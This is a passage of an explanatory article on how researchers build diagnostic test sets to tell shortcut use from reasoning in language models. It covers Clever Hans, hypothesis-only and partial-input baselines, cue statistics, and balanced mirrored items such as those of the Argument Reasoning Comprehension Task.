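# Building and reading diagnostic test sets that separate shortcut use from reasoning in language models

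## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set misses it

Researchers measure a language model's abilities by giving it test items with known answers and counting how many it gets right. That count doesn't show whether the model worked each problem out or relied on a surface pattern, such as the presence of a particular word, that happens to correlate with the right answers in that test set. In a diagnostic test set, these two methods lead to different answers, so a model relying on the pattern fails where a model doing the intended reasoning succeeds.

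Recent papers still report this problem. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats it as well documented that models can reach high benchmark scores through accidental correlations. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that language models often skip multi-step reasoning and rely on statistical associations that imitate its results.

### How models learn a task

During pre-training, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. Nobody has to label the text by hand. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can then adapt the resulting general model to particular tasks by fine-tuning or prompting.

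Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. The developer gives the model inputs paired with the desired outputs, which people have usually written or checked, and adjusts its parameters. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) lists question answering and summarisation among typical tasks.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model writes an answer. A prompt can also ask for intermediate steps before the answer. Developers now train reasoning models, which write out these steps without being asked.

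There is early evidence that a model can pick up a misleading pattern from the task examples used to fine-tune it. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that outputs a label and no reasoning. When prompted without any task examples, the model did well on items designed so that relying on shared words leads to wrong answers. As it was fine-tuned on more labelled data, it came to rely on shared words and did badly on those items. Prompting does not eliminate the problem, however. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight prompted models, including GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Accuracy usually fell on items with a misleading or distracting surface pattern, both when the models answered directly and when the prompt asked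 for written steps.

### Natural language inference

Much of this research uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (usually labeled "neutral").

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" in their instructions to the people writing examples. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the right label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may not be puppies and there is no stick in the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

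About 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses for this dataset of 570,152 pairs, producing one hypothesis per label for each premise. People who write to instructions fall into habits. For example, a worker can produce a sentence that follows from the premise by deleting some of its words. Du and colleagues suspect that many workers did this, because the entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter than the neutral ones.

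The labels also depend on whether both sentences are assumed to describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by having both sentences describe one scene, which mostly works. When they asked four more people to label about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Even a model that reasoned flawlessly would probably score a few points below 100% on a test set like this.

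### Shortcuts and cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but breaks down under harder conditions. Such a rule gives right answers on the usual data but is not a valid way to solve the problem. Shortcuts rely on cues, which are surface features of an item, such as the word "not", that predict the answer in a given dataset. Because cues are properties of the data, a dataset can contain many that a particular model ignores, and the model has a shortcut only if it uses them.

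The paper's simplest demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them accurately classified new pictures that kept this arrangement. When the experimenters removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

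At least three rules would have fitted those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since moons were smaller than stars. People favour shape, though nothing in the training data makes it a better rule than the others, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

An ordinary test set cannot tell these rules apart because of how researchers make it. They collect one pool of items, shuffle it and set part of it aside for testing. The two parts then follow the same distribution:

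P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

where X is an item and Y its label. This arrangement does catch a model that has merely memorised its training items, since the test items are new. It does not catch a shortcut. If the equation holds for whole items, it holds for every feature of them, so a word that goes with a label 80% of the time in training will go with it about 80% of the time in the test. Collecting more data rarely helps either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and a bigger pool made in the same way will have the same cue in it.

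### A toy case in numbers

Suppose a test has 100 items. Each item offers two answers, exactly one of which contains "not". The answer with "not" is right in 80 of the items, so a rule that always picks it scores 80% without using anything else in the item. Balancing the cue means rewriting the items so that the answer with "not" is right in only 50 of them, which lowers the rule's score to 50%. If the cue is reversed, so that the answer with "not" is always wrong, the rule scores 0%.

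We can compare this rule with two other imaginary models. The first works out 80 of every 100 problems and gets the rest wrong for reasons unrelated to the word "not". The second, a mixture, works out half the problems, spread evenly over the test, and picks the answer with "not" on the rest.

| Model | Ordinary set | Balanced set | Reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the answer with "not" | 80% | 50% | 0% |
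| Works out 80 problems in 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Works out half, picks "not" on the rest | 90% | 75% | 50% |

On the ordinary test set, the model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores the same as the model that relies entirely on reasoning, and the model that mixes the two scores higher than both. The reasoning model scores highest only when the shortcut's cue stops predicting the answer.

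The accuracy gap, which measures shortcut use, is accuracy on ordinary or cue-consistent items minus accuracy on matched diagnostic items. With the balanced set as the diagnostic set, the gap is 30 points for the pure shortcut, 15 for the mixture and zero for the reasoner. With the reversed set, it is 80, 40 and zero. The items need to be matched because longer or harder diagnostic items could create a gap unrelated to the cue.

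Reversing the cue gives the stronger signal. It also separates a model that follows the cue from one that guesses at random, which would score about 50% on all three sets. But a rule that always avoids "not" would score 100% on the reversed set, so reversing the cue creates a new one that a model trained on such items could exploit.

### Clever Hans

The standard example of being right for the wrong reasons is Clever Hans, a horse. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

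The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse correctly tapped out the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

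Hans was responding to the questioner's movements, which is matching in the sense just described. A questioner would lean forward slightly after posing the problem and then, without meaning to, jerk the head up when the taps reached the right number, and the horse would stop. Pfungst had already used large blinders to show that the signal was visual. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

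Von Osten's demonstrations worked like an ordinary test set, in that the questioner knew the answers and the cue was there every time. Pfungst's trials removed the cue, with one exception. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when he should have had no help, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the days in question.

Benjamin Heinzerling's 2019 essay in The Gradient, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, applied the story to BERT, an early pre-trained model that had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, apparently by exploiting words such as "not". Du and colleagues list "Clever Hans effect" and "right for wrong reasons" as two names for shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule of caution from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score well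 enough. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but Geirhos and colleagues add that neural networks may well acquire such abilities.

### What "reasoning" means in these tests

A test that separates shortcuts from reasoning needs a definition of reasoning, but researchers have not agreed on one. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the field's definitions and finds the word's meaning thoroughly unclear. A narrower, operational definition is enough for building tests. Under this definition, a model reasons on a task if its answer depends on the features that determine the right answer and on nothing else. In the example with the dogs, changing "field" to "living room" should change the model's verdict on "There are animals outdoors", but changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" should not.

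Several recent papers rely on a similar idea. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats invariance to surface changes as critical to robust reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) says valid reasoning should carry over between problems that share a deep structure but differ on the surface.

The definition also covers models that write out their steps. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classes a written chain of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes when a hint or loophole is present but fails once the experimenter removes it, however plausible the steps look. Plausible steps alone are weak evidence of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini-Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked for a step-by-step analysis. The model wrote a tidy numbered argument that wrongly concluded that the professor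 had recommended the bankers.

This working definition is open to fair objections. It concerns only inputs and answers, so a large enough lookup table could satisfy it without doing anything most people would call reasoning. It may also be too strict, since irrelevant wording sways people who can plainly reason. Whether a model that meets the definition also understands anything is a separate dispute. The definition is still useful because anyone can check whether a model meets it by changing an item and seeing what happens to the answer.

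### Four ways to build a diagnostic test set

Geirhos and colleagues say that an out-of-distribution test should really differ from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for current models. Requiring difficulty is a sensible way to focus limited effort, but when builders keep a test set because models fail on it, they can't use it to estimate how common the failure is.

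There are four main ways to build a diagnostic test set. Balancing adjusts the items so that a cue appears equally often with right and wrong answers, which removes the advantage of relying on it. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) describes one such cue, tokens that occur more often in correct answers. Targeting starts from a suspected shortcut and supplies items on which it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for three rules of thumb about sentence structure. Editing changes an existing item, and *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) sorts such changes by whether the right answer stays the same. Holding out keeps one type of inference out of the training data, or out of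 the examples in the prompt, and then tests the model on that type.

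## Removing part of the input to see what can be guessed

Before building a diagnostic test set, researchers need to know whether the ordinary one contains cues, and the usual first check is a partial-input test. The researcher deletes something the answer depends on, such as the premise of an NLI item or the question of a multiple-choice item, and measures how often a model still answers correctly. If the remaining text carries no information about the answer, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the model may be using a cue, general knowledge, or a memory of the item.

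The accuracy expected from guessing depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. With three equally common labels, it is 33%. But if 85% of the items have the same label, a model can score 85% by always giving that label, so researchers also compare partial-input scores with the score for always giving the most common label.

A researcher can train a new model on the shortened items, or take a model trained on whole items and delete the part only at test time. The two methods can give very different results. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) used the second method with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three pre-trained models that output only a label. Without the premises of the NLI dataset MNLI, the models scored between 35% and 36%, the same as always giving the most common label. But classifiers trained on MNLI's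 hypotheses alone score over 50%.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why the second kind of result is hard to interpret. A model that has only seen complete items may behave oddly when the premise is missing, whether or not it normally uses the premise. Training on the shortened items avoids this problem, but it tests a different model from the one people use, and it measures how well the dataset's answers can be guessed from partial input.

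### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In one of the best-known partial-input studies, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. The classifier, fastText, uses only the words in a sentence and the pairs of neighbouring words. They used SNLI, collected by Bowman and colleagues, and MNLI, whose makers followed a similar procedure with more varied text, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI's main test set, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%.

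Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets with a small neural network that also output only a label. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. On one dataset, generated automatically from an older one, it scored 86.6% from hypotheses alone, compared with 80.6% for the best published system using both sentences.

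On the other four datasets, the network learned only to predict the most common label. This gave 85.3% accuracy on one of them, which would look like a serious flaw in the dataset to anyone who hadn't checked the label frequencies.

To find the cues, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word goes with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If a word appears in 100 hypotheses and 90 of them are contradictions, the value for contradiction is 0.9, and a model can do well on those items by looking for that word. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information:

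PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranks words by their pointwise mutual information with each label, which is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. The paper first adds 100 to the counts so that rare words do not top the list because of a few chance matches.

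The results mostly seem to reflect the habits of people writing quickly. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because SNLI's photo captions mention so many dogs. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad", since the premise leaves these details open. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors".

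The last two words also appear in the example that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers, "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed people to write similar sentences. The neutral example about puppies running "to catch a stick" also contains the kind of added purpose that became a cue for neutral.

Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. The word-deleting habit that Du and colleagues suspected can't be the main explanation, since only 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

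Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Of the three full NLI models they tested, the strongest was DIIN, a neural network that gave only labels. It scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That seems plausible, but DIIN must have used something else for many of the hard items, because 72.7% is far above guessing and fastText scores zero on them by construction.

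### Commonsense questions and multiple-choice exams

The problem also occurs outside NLI. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) retrained two models, RoBERTa-Large and COMET(BART), on shortened items from four commonsense tasks. Both models have about 400 million parameters and picked answers without writing out any reasoning. COMET(BART) had also been trained on a database of commonsense facts.

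PIQA, one of the four tasks, gives a practical goal and two possible solutions. One item asks how to filter water while camping and offers a household filter jug or coffee filters. RoBERTa-Large scored 79.5% with the goal and 73.5% without it, where random guessing would give 50%. A model could beat guessing without the goal if the wrong solutions made no sense for any goal, but Branco and colleagues say this is not generally true of PIQA. The models also lost little accuracy on an argument-comprehension task when the stated reason was removed.

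Guessing was much less successful on CommonsenseQA. Without the question, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, RoBERTa-Large fell to 24.5%, again about chance, while COMET(BART) still scored 34.4%.

Branco and colleagues found no simple explanation for the high scores. About 13% of PIQA's items shared sequences of words with the models' pre-training data, but leaving those items out changed RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on complete items by less than a point. No individual words predicted the answers well enough to explain the scores either. A partial-input test can show that something gives the answer away without identifying what it is.

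A model's failure on a partial-input test is weaker evidence than its success, because another model may find cues that the first one missed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only the answer choices from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten choices per question. The model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after they fine-tuned it to answer from the choices, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

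GoldenSwag is a filtered version of an older dataset, HellaSwag, made partly because prompted models could pick the right ending without seeing the beginning. As intended, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when the beginning was removed. But in a stricter test, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on the endings alone and scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models make the right answer easier to guess without the question. MMLU-Pro adds wrong choices written by GPT-4 Turbo to an older test, MMLU, which should have made guessing harder. But without the question, the fine-tuned model scored 31 points above chance on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 points above chance on MMLU, where it scored 39%.

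### Deleting words and shuffling them

A researcher can also make finer edits than removing a whole sentence, such as deleting only the nouns or scrambling the word order. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used such edits to investigate why language models still do well on damaged NLI items that people find hard or impossible to label. The models may be exploiting cues that survive the edits, and they may also recognise the items from pre-training.

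Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 themselves, and used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 through an online service. All had to answer in one word with no written reasoning, except Grok 4.7, which cannot run without reasoning first. For comparison, they included older models fine-tuned on the tasks, such as RoBERTa.

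There were 19 kinds of damage. Some removed one class of words, such as nouns or verbs, from both sentences. Others kept only certain classes, shuffled single words or short runs of words, or removed the premise. The main comparison was between MNLI and ANLI, a newer NLI dataset. ANLI's makers asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which makes easy cues less likely.

Models start from different accuracies, so a plain drop in points can mislead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

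R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Here the perturbed score is accuracy on the damaged items and the clean score is accuracy on the originals. A model that loses no accuracy gets 100, and one that falls to chance gets 0. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

Removing words from items also pushes language models towards a single answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on the originals. Its raw accuracy fell so far that R was only 22%. But some of that loss reflects a general preference for one label, and the model's scores still contained information about each item's correct label.

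To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored each possible answer by the log-probability the model assigns to it. For each kind of damage, they subtracted each answer's average score over all items, then took the answer with the highest remaining score as the model's answer. If "neutral" scores well on every item, an item now counts as neutral only when "neutral" scores unusually well on it. The correction, which does not use the right answers, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R from 22% to 49%.

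The table gives R for items without nouns. The last two columns are for items written for Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, half imitating MNLI and half avoiding its cues.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
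| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 (uncorrected) | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, uncorrected) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every model that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36–72% on MNLI and only 14–29% on ANLI. The 36% is for Mistral Large 3, and that figure is probably too low because the model's answer scores were unavailable. Size made little difference. The larger OLMo 3 model kept 70% on MNLI and the smaller one 68%. Shuffling all the words produced the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI, and the two OLMo models fell almost to chance on ANLI.

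The ANLI figures are less precise than they look. OLMo 3 7B was only about 18 points above chance on the original ANLI items, so one point of accuracy changes its R by more than five points. Still, the contrast with MNLI is large and appears in every model that answered directly.

Grok 4.7 does not fit this pattern. It scored 77.9% on the original ANLI items and 71.8% on MNLI, and with nouns removed it kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MNLI. Perhaps writing out reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues. But this result comes from one model on 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution.

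### Cues or memory

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models could have seen it in pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in several ways. They first hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, it succeeded 43–70% of the time, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could have copied it rather than remembered it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, success fell to 23–35%, and the model recovered words from ANLI about as often as from MNLI.

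Another test measured how predictable each item's least likely words were to a model, since these words should be more predictable in memorised text. Parts of ANLI were the most predictable to OLMo 3 32B, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia. A search of an earlier OLMo model's public pre-training data supported this explanation. It found text from about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. The search rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset.

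If exposure to the text made models robust, then, damaging ANLI should have affected them less. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises were in the OLMo data with items whose premises were not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these differences went in both directions. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and the training data of most of the models is secret, so some models may still have memorised the text.

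The evidence that models use cues is more direct. A simple classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 54.3% of the test items right. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on those items than on the rest. It lost more on those items when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never". Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern, but the models run through the online service did not. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier got right than on the rest.

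To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. The prompts for some hypotheses used MNLI's instructions and examples, while others said to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items where all the labels matched the intended one. That left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid those cues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

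As the table shows, when the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, although the difference was only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed for all seven models tested this way, which kept 42–59% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. Memorization cannot explain either result, since the items were new.

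The result calls for some caution because most of the new items had only one label, from a volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The imitation of MNLI also somewhat exaggerated MNLI's cues, since the hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on it, 11 points more than on MNLI itself. But length or general difficulty can't easily explain the reversal, which is the study's strongest evidence that surviving cues keep accuracy up.

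The models also scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could draw these inferences without the familiar cues, even though the cues helped them when the nouns were missing.

A model can score well on partial input without using a shortcut if it already knows the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies passages of evidence with each question. When they removed the passages, five models answering without written reasoning retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance, here measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no" questions. A classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than always answering "yes", so the models most likely knew the biology already.

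### Multiple choice without the question

Knowledge can also help, less obviously, when a model sees the answer choices but not the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, both directly and after writing out its reasoning.

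Every model scored above chance when given only the answer choices. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives about 25%. In 2021, RoBERTa-Large scored at chance on the harder part of the same dataset, so even if current models can't guess a dataset's answers, later models may soon be able to.

Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when models were given just the answer choices. Asking for longer reasoning raised choices-only accuracy slightly.

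The models' written reasoning shows how they might be guessing. Balepur and colleagues read 180 examples on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. In one, the choices were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model tried several ways of grouping them, inferred that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", and picked trees.

Models often reconstructed the question this way. When they answered correctly, their guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when they answered incorrectly. Models also recalled facts about the choices and ruled out statements that were false in any context.

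Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics would expect. In one item, a model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". Another item asked which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Seeing only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle and got the item wrong.

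A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues tested this and found that GPT-5 could usually predict a model's answer from its reasoning, and that models mentioned planted cues, such as a duplicated choice. They still treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems right. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions before, although none of the questions the models guessed matched the original word for word.

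*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a stricter test for shortcuts. Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reason about the choices and guess the question. The test flags an item only if the models get the answer right and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. On HellaSwag, 31% remained.

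Whether the other 77% of TruthfulQA's items are fine depends on what the test is for. A model that works out a missing question from four choices has used knowledge and some ingenuity, but it has also shown that the item can be answered without the question. That makes the item a poor test of whether models use the information they are given.

### Guessable items and models that guess

We can conclude from a partial-input score that a model can guess an item, but not that a model guesses when it has the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to training a person on examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant part of each example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if everything is visible.

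They tested this with a RoBERTa-base model that was fine-tuned on complete items and output only labels. They chose items that a simpler model could solve from cues, usually without the premise, and then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one item, the premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," contradicted it. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same label both times.

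Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 items from SNLI in this way and 300 from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa usually changed its answer correctly, scoring 75–76% on the related task and between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI. It scored only 42% on the sixth kind, neutral items that became entailments. A model that used only the words and short phrases in both sentences scored 16% on the edited SNLI items.

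So RoBERTa was not simply ignoring the premise, but it averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of the difference may come from harder or more debatable items, and some from cues that still favoured the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger describe partial-input scores as "agnostic warning signs", which fits this mixed result better than their paper's title does.

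Elazar and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion with a test that needs no manual editing. They replaced the premise with one from a random other item, which usually makes the two sentences unrelated and the correct label neutral. They then counted how often a model that had first answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer.

The result depended heavily on the dataset. Fine-tuned models, none of which wrote out reasoning, changed their answers after the swap at least 97% of the time on RTE, a small NLI dataset with few hypothesis cues. On MNLI the rate ranged from 47% to 82%, so these models often kept a label that only the original premise could have justified. On reading-comprehension datasets, models almost always changed their answers. Models trained on part of the input did well on both MNLI and the reading-comprehension datasets, so a strong partial-input score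 did not reliably indicate whether models would ignore the swap.

The examples in a prompt also mattered. A version of GPT-3 that answered directly changed its answer for 93% of the MNLI swaps when its prompt contained no solved examples. With nine examples, it changed its answer for 62%, although its accuracy on ordinary items had gone up.

Swapping premises has its own limitation, since it can miss a model's reliance on word overlap. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis have many words in common would correctly change its answer after almost every swap.

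## Balancing the labels so that a cue carries no information

If a partial-input test shows that a dataset contains cues, its builders can try to make those cues useless by balancing the items. The neatest method is to pair every item with a mirrored copy, altered so that the same surface cues go with the opposite label.

### An argument and two warrants

The best-known example is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which prompted Heinzerling's comparison with Clever Hans. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the assumption, usually unstated, that connects a reason to a claim.

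In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do. People who avoided Google would then end up there anyway, so the reason would support the opposite claim. Every wrong warrant in the dataset is meant to reverse the argument in this way.

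Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on 1,210 such items. BERT scored each warrant together with the claim and reason and picked the one with the higher score, without writing out any reasoning. The best of 20 runs got 77% of the test items right, the median run got 71%, and five runs failed to learn the task at all. People without training on the task averaged 80%. The 77% was surprising because the items require knowledge that nobody had supplied, and all but one of the systems in an earlier competition had scored 60% or less.

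To look for cues, Niven and Kao defined three measures. For a word k and a dataset of n items:

applicability α = number of items in which k occurs in only one of the two warrants

productivity π = (number of those items in which the warrant containing k is right) / α

coverage ξ = α / n

Productivity measures how reliable a cue is, and coverage measures how often a model could use it. With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. A rule that picks the warrant containing "not" when only one does, and guesses otherwise, would score about 57% (0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50%).

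That is far from 77%, and on the test items alone the productivity of "not" was only 52%. So "not" by itself explains little of BERT's score. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do" and "are". BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it.

A partial-input test gave stronger evidence. BERT's best run scored 71% from the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. The mirrored items are a better test of that conclusion. The sum isn't very convincing, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments, and the gains need not add up in a model given the full input.

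Because each wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, Niven and Kao could mirror an item by negating its claim and swapping the labels. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. The balanced test set contains both versions, so each warrant is right once and wrong once. Any cue in the warrants, even one nobody has noticed, therefore has a productivity of exactly 50%. A model that ignores the claim must choose the same warrant both times and get one item wrong.

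Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the balanced set. The average score was 50%, and the best run scored 53%, which was 24 points below the best run on the original items. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

That seems fair for BERT as they trained it. But the original training items let a model do well without reading the claim, so the result doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task. When Niven and Kao balanced the training items too, BERT scored above chance. They attributed this to cues in the combination of claim and warrant, which negating the claim does not remove, but left the evidence for a later paper.

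### When balancing leaves accuracy intact

Kavumba and colleagues got a very different result with COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives. Each COPA item gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is the more likely cause or effect. For the premise "The woman hummed to herself", the alternatives are that she was in a good mood and that she was nervous.

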